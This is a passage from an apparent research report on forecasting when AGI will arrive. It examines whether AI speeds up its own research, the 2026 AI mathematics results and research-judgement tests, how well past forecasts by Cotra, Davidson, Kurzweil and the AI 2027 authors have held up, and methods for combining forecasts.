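Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

At the threshold, better tools just make up for harder problems. With a return of 1, researchers need twice the effort to double efficiency again in the same time. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, the 4.5 points from one doubling roughly double that effort. If each point adds less, the next doubling takes longer and the loop gradually slows.

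To see where AI stood, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold benefit at the end, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, effort would rise only about 1.5-fold with each doubling of efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overstate the benefit and because labour is only one input to research. If the true benefit were twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point.

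The threshold is uncertain as well. With Anson Ho's faster guess for algorithmic progress, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The numbers now public aren't enough to tell whether AI is above the threshold.

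Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a change soon, because 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The METR study, published two months after their paper, gives slight evidence of the same pattern. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with its best internal model was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher.

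Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. The paper describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can reduce the compute for only one. Cutting that process's compute tenfold lowers the total to 55, and cutting it to zero lowers it to 50. So efficiency can at most double until AI also improves the other process. Some methods also have an obvious ceiling. If the chips already do useful work half the time, better software can at most double their output.

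Compute could run short as well, especially if new algorithms work only at a larger scale. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI may become much better at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at work where success is hard to define or slow to appear. Epoch AI found signs of this in April 2026. Three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. A narrow acceleration could still lead to AGI if it produced a much better way for AI to learn, but forecasters can't assume that all abilities will improve faster at the same time.

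### Mathematics as a test of base rates

A historical rate can fail badly once AI starts doing the work, and mathematics is an example. The conjectures in the AI Impacts study had a half-life of 117 years, so mathematicians settled about 0.6% of the open ones each year.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each of which had been open for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026). A model also turned every proof into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computation used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at list prices. In September another OpenAI model resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. It is less clear how much of the credit for that proof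 belongs to AI, because Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished work by outside mathematicians.

A list of successes gives no rate without the number of attempts. OpenAI's October release is more useful because it has a rough denominator. Retraction Watch reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, put the number of problems that the model had tried at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt:

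372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

At 0.6% a year, mathematicians would settle about 24 of 4,000 problems in the first year and take about 16 years to settle 372.

The comparison is imperfect. AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia, which favours famous ones, while many of OpenAI's 4,000 may have had little attention. OpenAI also counted partial progress, whereas a conjecture leaves the AI Impacts list only when someone settles it. OpenAI withdrew three papers a day later over a sign error, but this hardly changes the total. A single batch also doesn't give a yearly rate, because the model presumably solved the problems within its reach and would probably solve far fewer on a second attempt.

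Partial progress alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if only one in 16 of the 372 results were a full solution, the batch would still match the number of solutions the old rate predicts for a year. The difference in difficulty is harder to correct for, and only a trial of AI on the original Wikipedia list would remove it.

A forecaster who had used the 117-year half-life as a prior for 2026 would have been far too pessimistic. A forecast for a missing idea in AI could be too pessimistic in the same way, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof within minutes or hours, so a model can quickly discard failed attempts. Testing a new way for AI to learn on the job may take a large training run and months of observation.

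Proving theorems may not do much to speed up AI itself. The August results cover fields such as high-dimensional geometry, group theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography, none of which is about how neural networks learn. They also cover arithmetic circuit complexity, which is closer because it studies how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. But a theorem about the smallest possible number of steps doesn't necessarily give engineers a faster program, just as Cybenko's theorem gave them no way to find the right network.

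The skill behind the proofs is a more likely route. A model that can follow a long argument and notice its own mistakes should also be better at finding faster code, where a test quickly shows whether an idea worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with such optimisation and less with new network designs, which cost more to test. They also expect an uneven period in which AI solves old mathematical puzzles while messier fields advance slowly. The results of 2026 look like the start of such a period, so they are weak evidence that AI will soon find whatever AGI still lacks.

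### Whether AI can tell good research from bad

AI can produce research ideas that experts like. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others, involving more than 100 language researchers, in which AI-generated ideas scored well against human ones. But a promising idea can still fail when someone tries it. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt four research projects by itself and found weaknesses both in its choice of ideas and in how it carried them out.

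The evidence that AI has good research judgement is weaker. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

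With only 92 pairs, guessing would produce a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the August result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The November scores suggest that the models' judgement of this kind hasn't improved along with their mathematics and programming, but there are too few pairs to show that newer models are worse.

METR's November tests suggest the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

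Anthropic's evidence is more favourable. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result may also reflect a different skill, since choosing the next step in an ongoing project could be easier for AI than judging a whole proposal before work begins.

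At OpenAI, people still supply most of the main ideas. iXBT reports that post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers had developed some ideas with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

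Small differences in judgement add up over a project. Suppose a project requires five choices, each between a good option and a bad one. Someone who is right 77% of the time gets all five right in 27% of projects, while someone who is right 60% of the time does so in 8%. Experiments can catch the wrong choices, so a company with poor judges can compensate by testing more ideas. That works well when a test takes minutes on one chip, but badly when ideas show their value only in a large training run, because AI with weak judgement would use up the compute that the company needs for everything else.

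## How past forecasts have fared

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet grade a forecast of its date. But people can check some of the numbers used in the forecasts, such as how fast companies would increase their spending on training. Compute-based forecasts contain many more checkable numbers than idea-based ones.

### Cotra's and Davidson's inputs

In 2025 John Crox compared the trends in Davidson's 2023 model with newer data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, applies most of Crox's criticisms to Cotra's 2020 model too. He judges that both forecasters were close on spending and on the price of computation. They left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Alexander thinks their worst error was expecting algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated a factor of three.

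Cotra had evidence of faster progress but deliberately chose a slower rate:

| Evidence | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Solving a standard set of optimisation problems, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9 |
| Grace's six areas of computing | 13–36 months | 1.3–1.9 |
| Cotra's assumption for a transformative model | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4 |

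The third row gives a colleague's reading of Grace's study, which Cotra had not examined in detail. She thought that methods would be hard to tune for a model nobody has built, and that a transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer a faster rate.

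Later research suggests that Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already found the simplest improvements for it, while much more remained to be found at the frontier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected to her use of single values for uncertain rates.

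The error has a large effect on the date. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, the faster growth moves the date for crossing the model's twelve orders of magnitude from about 2042 to about 2032. Crox's own growth rates are further apart:

| Figures from | Expected yearly growth | Later estimate | Years at the expected rate | Years at the later estimate |
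|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6 | 10.7 | 22 | 12 |
| Crox | 2.5 | 12 | 30 | 11 |

The later estimates differ only because Crox used a factor of about four for physical compute and Alexander used 3.6. Both then multiplied by three for algorithms.

The expected rates are harder to reconcile. Crox took 2.5-fold a year from the settings of Davidson's model, in which spending on training grows about 1.9-fold a year, algorithms improve by about a quarter and hardware improves slowly. Cotra's trends after 2025 give nearly the same total. Alexander's 3.6-fold a year would require physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year. He may have included the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise quickly, or he may have mistakenly used his figure for the measured growth of physical compute, which is also 3.6. Crox's rate fits Cotra's published median of 2052 better, because it gives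 30 years from 2020, or 2050.

Cotra's forecast of spending in 2025 was fairly close for one made five years earlier. She expected that year's largest training run to cost $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which came out that February. But training costs have been rising much faster than the doubling every two years that she assumed from 2025 on.

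Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured in logarithms, according to Alexander's figures, but only about half according to Crox's, with physical compute accounting for the rest. Using Crox's figures, correcting the growth in algorithms alone would move the forecast date from 2050 to about 2036, and correcting the growth in physical compute alone would move it to about 2037.

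Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress also look too strict. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms would have reached her 100-fold limit for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in just over four years.

### Crox's rerun

Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model, which moved the predicted date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the new date to Epoch AI's growth rates, but those rates alone moved the prediction only to late 2034.

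Crox also lowered the compute requirement. He estimated that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that it had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes a million times more effective compute. This put the requirement at 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 5,000 times lower than Davidson's 10³⁶. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built scenarios in which growth slowed by different amounts. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of about 2030.

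The rerun therefore only weakly supports the biological anchors, because Crox replaced the requirement that came from the brain. His replacement is also uncertain, since he considered anything from 1% to 10% of research tasks plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data.

His most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has almost certainly failed. His central scenario had AI automating at least 20% of AI research tasks by then. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its measured research and development in August, which is roughly in line with the central scenario, but a person still supervised that work.

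Alexander also defends the anchors by arguing that the forecast date would barely change if Cotra kept only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He thinks METR's time horizons rule out her short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people hours, and he considers a horizon of years unlikely too.

The comparison with METR confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is how long training has to wait for feedback, while METR's is the length of task that the finished model can do. Much of the ability of today's models comes from training to predict the next token, which has about the shortest feedback horizon possible, and they can now do some tasks that take a person a day. If anything, this supports Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

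### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious. Japan's Earth Simulator passed his estimate of the brain's speed in 2002, eight years before he expected a supercomputer to do so, and a $700 graphics card passed it in 2017, 13 years before his date for personal computers. Yet no supercomputer had human-level intelligence in 2010. By 1999, Moravec had moved his date for human-level AI to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project.

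Kurzweil made the opposite error and was too optimistic about hardware. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ operations a second in the early 2020s. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performed about a thirtieth as many and cost roughly $10,000, so it fell short of his forecast by a factor of about 300 per dollar. Some consumer graphics cards came closer. His date for human-level AI, 2029, could still turn out to be right, but the hardware calculation would be only part of the reason.

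Since 2001, Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. One outcome can't show whether a 50% forecast was good, but he kept that date for many years while most researchers thought it was far too early.

The AI Futures Project considers the record of these three forecasters surprisingly good compared with what most of their contemporaries would have said. That seems fair for Kurzweil and Legg. But people today are more likely to remember old forecasters whose dates now look plausible. A proper test would cover every hardware-based forecast of the period, including any forgotten ones that predicted human-level AI for 1995.

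### *AI 2027* and its authors

Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. One miss was AI propaganda, which one of the authors has acknowledged has been less effective than feared, according to Second Thoughts.

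*AI 2027* came with five research appendices and code for its simulations. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* notes that none of *AI 2027*'s authors considered 2027 the median year for the events they describe. They argued only that 2027 was plausible. The two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes, and the project's later corrections confirmed that it did.

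Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that the authors had delayed their forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that these articles compared an old most likely year with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median can be years later than the most likely year. The authors' medians for AGI had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied:

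| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The project reconstructed the 2018 figure from a probability Kokotajlo had given for 2040, and his definition of the event varied over the years. Even so, the forecasts have shifted a lot. Lifland's median moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, then almost four years further away in the next nine months. By November 2026, both forecasters' dates had moved much closer again.

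*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it made specific predictions for each few months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found large differences between them:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025. They had predicted 85%, from a starting point of 72%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
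- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company got there in June.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- Compute grew mostly as predicted, except perhaps in the largest training run.

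The overall figure of 65% comes from averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, after dropping some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and leading American companies had not reached the security level in the scenario.

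The authors' worst result on AI capabilities was for how much AI speeds up software research. The speed-up was 17% of what they had predicted. They attributed part of the shortfall to a lower estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their grade for this prediction, one of the most important, went from very late to early within a year, mostly because of METR's report, which was heavily redacted. Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI.

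### Forecasts from ideas

The Median Group's model predicts a steady number of insights a year, which somebody could check by extending the group's list. But it may take decades to see which recent ideas were as important as the LSTM. The model makes no other prediction about the years before AGI, so it is hard to test until AGI arrives.

The Median Group's model gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by then, so the two forecasts can be compared after that date. If both targets are met by 2030, the result will favour the Direct Approach by a factor of about 14. If neither is met, it will favour the Median Group's model by a factor of only about two, because the Direct Approach also gave a 43% chance of a later date.

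Other forecasts from the pace of research are easier to check, and they have done badly. Forecasts based on the answers about language that Hanson collected and on the half-life of mathematical conjectures both extrapolated a rate of human progress and missed a sharp acceleration.

Nobody can grade Yudkowsky's prediction of a new paradigm, because he and his critics never agreed on what would count.

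### Whether the compute models succeeded

Alexander gives the compute models a good deal of credit. When many people doubted that AI would improve smoothly as effective compute grew, Cotra bet that it would, and so far it has. He thinks her 2020 forecast would still have looked good six years later if she had correctly estimated just two inputs, compute growth and algorithmic progress.

A less generous reading is that the models worked for hardware, which already had decades of data, but failed on the one input that measures ideas. Anyone who doubted in 2020 that the pace of ideas could be extrapolated would have been right about Cotra's estimate.

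Both readings are too simple. On Crox's figures, the models underestimated physical compute almost as badly as algorithmic progress. The size of the algorithmic error is also disputed, because estimates of past progress vary widely. Cotra's rate of 1.3 a year is below the low end of the 2024 estimate for language models, so it was probably too low. But the gains that don't depend on growing compute may be as low as 1.1 to 1.3 a year, close to what she assumed. Some of her apparent error about ideas may therefore have come from expecting too little compute.

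The larger problem with Alexander's defence is that he corrects the inputs after seeing the data. Anyone who relied on Cotra's original model in 2020 would have been badly prepared for dates as early as the median forecasts made in early 2026. The model was most useful as a list of quantities to watch. When Epoch AI measured those quantities, forecasters could see which assumptions had failed and by how much, which they couldn't have done if the model had given only a date.

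The corrected date of 2030 doesn't show that the method works either. It matched expectations when Alexander wrote, but expectations change quickly. In January 2026, Crox's 2030 was about five years earlier than Lifland's median, but by November it looked late to Lifland. Mother Jones describes the people most alarmed about AI as a small world whose premises remain contested, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. If AGI still hasn't arrived in 2045, Cotra's original forecast will look better than the corrected one.

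## Comparing and combining the forecasts

Idea-based and compute-based forecasts are hard to compare because they use different units, insights and FLOP. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) put both on a common scale. It treated AI research as a long series of attempts to build AGI, all of which had failed so far. It counted the attempts in three ways: by calendar years, by researchers' work (a rough stand-in for the pace of ideas) and by the growth of compute.

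Davidson required AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year, this person heard only how much research and compute had gone into AI, and that AGI still didn't exist. Davidson asked what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

### From sunrises to AGI

The method extends a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *d* days, and put the chance of another sunrise at (*d* + 1) ÷ (*d* + 2). The formula adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, so three sunrises in a row don't make a fourth look certain.

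For AGI, Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year, and this chance of 16 more failures in a row:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considered this much too high because of the probability the rule starts with. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the rule would have given the founders of the field in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The result also depends on the length of an attempt. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance of success within ten years from 91% to 99%.

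Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability that he based on the history of technology. If it is 1/*N*, it is as if one success and *N* − 1 failures had happened before the count began. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*)

When someone multiplies the chances of failure for the next *m* attempts, nearly everything cancels, as it did above. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

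*m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

His central choice for *N* was 300. After 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

1 − 363/379 = 16/379 ≈ 4%

He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses a little background knowledge where Laplace's rule uses none.

The formula is closely related to Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm. After 64 years, Lindy's law gives a median wait of another 64 years. Davidson's version effectively adds 299 years to the time already past, so the median wait from 2020 is 363 years. He explains the need for such an addition with the example of a new building. Lindy's law predicts that a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for about another month, but anyone who knows about buildings expects it to last for decades. People in 1956 similarly had reason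 to think that an ambitious research project would take a long time.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson compared AGI with four groups of earlier or competing projects:

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
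| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. He then lowered the estimate because the list leaves out failures. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. The last row uses AI Impacts' study of conjectures again and converts its half-life of 117 years into a yearly chance. Davidson thought it had the best data of the four but was the least relevant.

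He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers of the report suggested other comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply. A forecaster who gave weight to the comparison with ancient ambitions would presumably choose a much lower probability.

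The first-trial probability affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Setting it at 1/100 gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 only raises the central result from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The long record of failure is therefore weak evidence about the next few decades. With the central settings, 64 years without AGI lowered its yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. This method puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% only if one would have expected in 1956 that AGI would take more than 1,500 years. Decades of failed attempts don't justify such a low number on their own, though sceptics can have other good reasons for it.

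### Why faster-growing inputs give earlier dates

Davidson's second method counts each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as one attempt to reach AGI. He derived this from a version of Jones's research production function. If ideas become harder to find, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by the same percentage, whether in 1960 or 2020. Davidson then assumed that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success.

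He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same answer as before. For the typical rate he used 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers:

log(1.11) ÷ log(1.043) ≈ 2.5

Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40:

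40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

Faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts. When the first-trial probability is low, the failures make little difference, so the extra attempts double the estimate. But if an input grows at a steady rate, the 16 years to 2036 always contain a fifth of all the attempts from 1956 to 2036, so the estimate can't rise above about 20% however fast the growth. A higher estimate requires growth that speeds up, or counting attempts from a later year.

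The third count treats each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run as one attempt. Davidson started from the amount of compute a dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3. To convert compute into research, he used the AlexNet study. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about five and a half times while total AI research roughly doubled, so he counted five doublings of compute as one doubling of research.

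This forecast gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Companies passed $100 million per training run long ago.

Davidson averaged these results with three others that use biological anchors, which raised his estimate for compute to 15%. Two of the three start the count only at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what a brain uses in two weeks, on the theory that no smaller training run could have produced AGI. GPT-3's training used only about 300 times that much compute. This late start excludes nearly all the failures since 1956, which raises the probability.

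His results for AGI by 2036 were:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave each input a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He thought the last two deserved credit for using more information but also relied on more speculation, and he judged that these considerations roughly balanced.

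He then adjusted the weights according to how well each count had predicted the absence of AGI in 2020. The calendar count had given an 82% chance of no AGI by then, and the research count 65%. Equal starting weights for those two would have become 56% and 44%. The combined forecast in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For 2036, Davidson considered anything from 1% to 18% defensible.

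### What the framework leaves out

Research builds on earlier results, so it isn't a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success. Davidson discussed this objection in his reply to reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tested a version in which AGI consists of many independent pieces, keeping the chance of success within a century at 25%. With 100 pieces, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 6.9%, because some of the probability shifts from early success to later decades.

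That reply works only for someone who has no idea how many pieces are still missing. The framework excludes such knowledge by design, along with everything else about what AI can do. Davidson listed this among its main weaknesses.

The effect is easy to see by repeating the calendar calculation at the end of 2026. There are now 70 failed years, and ten remain until 2036:

10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9) ≈ 2.6%

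Under Davidson's prior, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% to 2.6% over the years in which AI went from GPT-3 to systems that can do some tasks that take a person a day. The arithmetic is right, but hardly anyone who had watched those years would accept the conclusion. Davidson described the prior as a starting point and said that people who trust more detailed evidence should rely on it less.

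### Three ways to combine two probabilities

Whether a new idea is a shortcut or a requirement decides how its probability combines with that of scaling, but forecasters may also see the two as rival accounts of progress. Suppose that scaling alone has a 40% chance of producing AGI by some date, and a new idea has a 20% chance:

| Relationship | Calculation | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 | 52% |
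| AGI needs both | 0.4 × 0.2 | 8% |
| They are rival accounts, each equally likely to be right | ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 | 30% |

The last row applies to a forecaster who doesn't know which account of AI progress to believe. Each weight is the probability that an account is right, so the weights must add up to one. Averaging is a mistake if both routes could lead to AGI, because scaling alone would give a 40% chance, and a second route can't reduce that to 30%.

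The first two rows assume that scaling and the new idea succeed or fail independently. This is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Suppose compute has a 50% chance of growing quickly. If it does, scaling has a 70% chance of success and the idea 35%. If it grows slowly, the chances are 10% and 5%. The overall chances are still 40% and 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 52% to 47.5%, because they tend to fail together. The chance that both succeed rises from 8% to 12.5%.

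The error grows with the number of requirements. Davidson considered a case in which three independent pieces of AGI were still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous rule, which gives each piece a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, the chance of completing all three is only 0.8%. He called the independence assumption aggressive because it implies that quick success with a thousand other pieces would be no reason for optimism about the last three.

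A published forecast of whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, has the same structure. According to Epoch AI, it estimates separate dates for sufficient computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, and takes the latest. The model treats the scanning and neuroscience dates as independent, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

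Shared inputs cause a related problem when forecasters treat several forecasts as separate evidence. Suppose someone gives AGI by some date a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a forecast that justifies tripling the odds. The new odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, independent forecast of equal strength would raise them to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the second forecaster used the same data and assumptions as the first, the probability should stay at 43%.

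Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts share some inputs. Davidson took his estimates of the compute that evolution used and the future price of computation from a draft of Cotra's report, and both relied on the AlexNet study. This overlap distorts an average of their forecasts less than it distorts a product of their odds, since two copies of the same number average to that number. But averaging may still give a shared input more influence than the forecaster intended.

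### How Epoch AI weighted the models

Epoch AI's 2023 review is the best-documented attempt to combine such forecasts. Eight staff members said how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and Epoch AI averaged their answers:

| Model | Average weight | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | 20% |
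| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | 21% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 88% |
| The Median Group's insights | 0.03 | 8% | 15% |
| Combined | – | 27% | 54% |

The third model builds on Robin Hanson's work on rare shifts to much faster economic growth, and estimates how many times the economy will double before the next shift. The combined figures differ slightly from the weighted sums of the rows because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before combining them.

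The combined median was 2089, but staff members who had read the same models weighted them very differently. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave them 0.14. The first person's weights give about a 41% chance by 2050, and the second's give about 16%.

Epoch AI treated the models as rival accounts and averaged their probabilities. It used a different rule for five forecasts that came from judgement: a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, and the personal views of Cotra and Karnofsky. Each of these already tries to take everything into account, so Epoch AI combined their odds by multiplying them and taking a root, with adjustments for the weights. For two equally weighted forecasts of 1% and 60%:

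√(1/99 × 60/40) ≈ 0.12, or a probability of 11%

A plain average would give 30.5%. The odds method treats the 1% as a sign that the forecaster has strong evidence against the event. That can be reasonable for a person who has considered everything, but a model may give 1% only because it leaves out a route to AGI.

The five judgements had a combined median of 2045, which was 44 years earlier than the models' median. Epoch AI thought most of these forecasters probably relied on recent progress and trends in research inputs, and gave little weight to historical base rates. The two sets of forecasts overlap, because Cotra's personal forecast comes from an updated version of her model. Staff who trusted her model tended to give her personal forecast more weight too.

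These weights are now mostly of historical interest because the review predates METR's time horizons and the AI Futures Model. Nobody has published a comparable set that includes them.

### The 2026 review of forecasting methods

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed the field again. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised it. The review divides forecasts of AGI into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, compute-based models, and extrapolations of measured trends, with no category for forecasts based on counting insights.

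In their review, Sarma and colleagues present the need for new ideas as a view that some experts hold. One group expects scaling to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Another thinks AGI needs anything from better architectures to a wholly new approach, with dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. A third group mainly doubts that AGI would change the economy quickly. The review includes no method for estimating how long it would take to find a new approach.

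Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments and companies identify the view of technological change behind each forecast and prepare for several of these views, rather than average the forecasts as if they were independent data points. This avoids the false precision of a combined median. But anyone with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each possibility, which implicitly gives each one a weight.

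According to the review, several forecasting methods now give earlier dates than they used to. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. The forecast from surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues think that the agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence.

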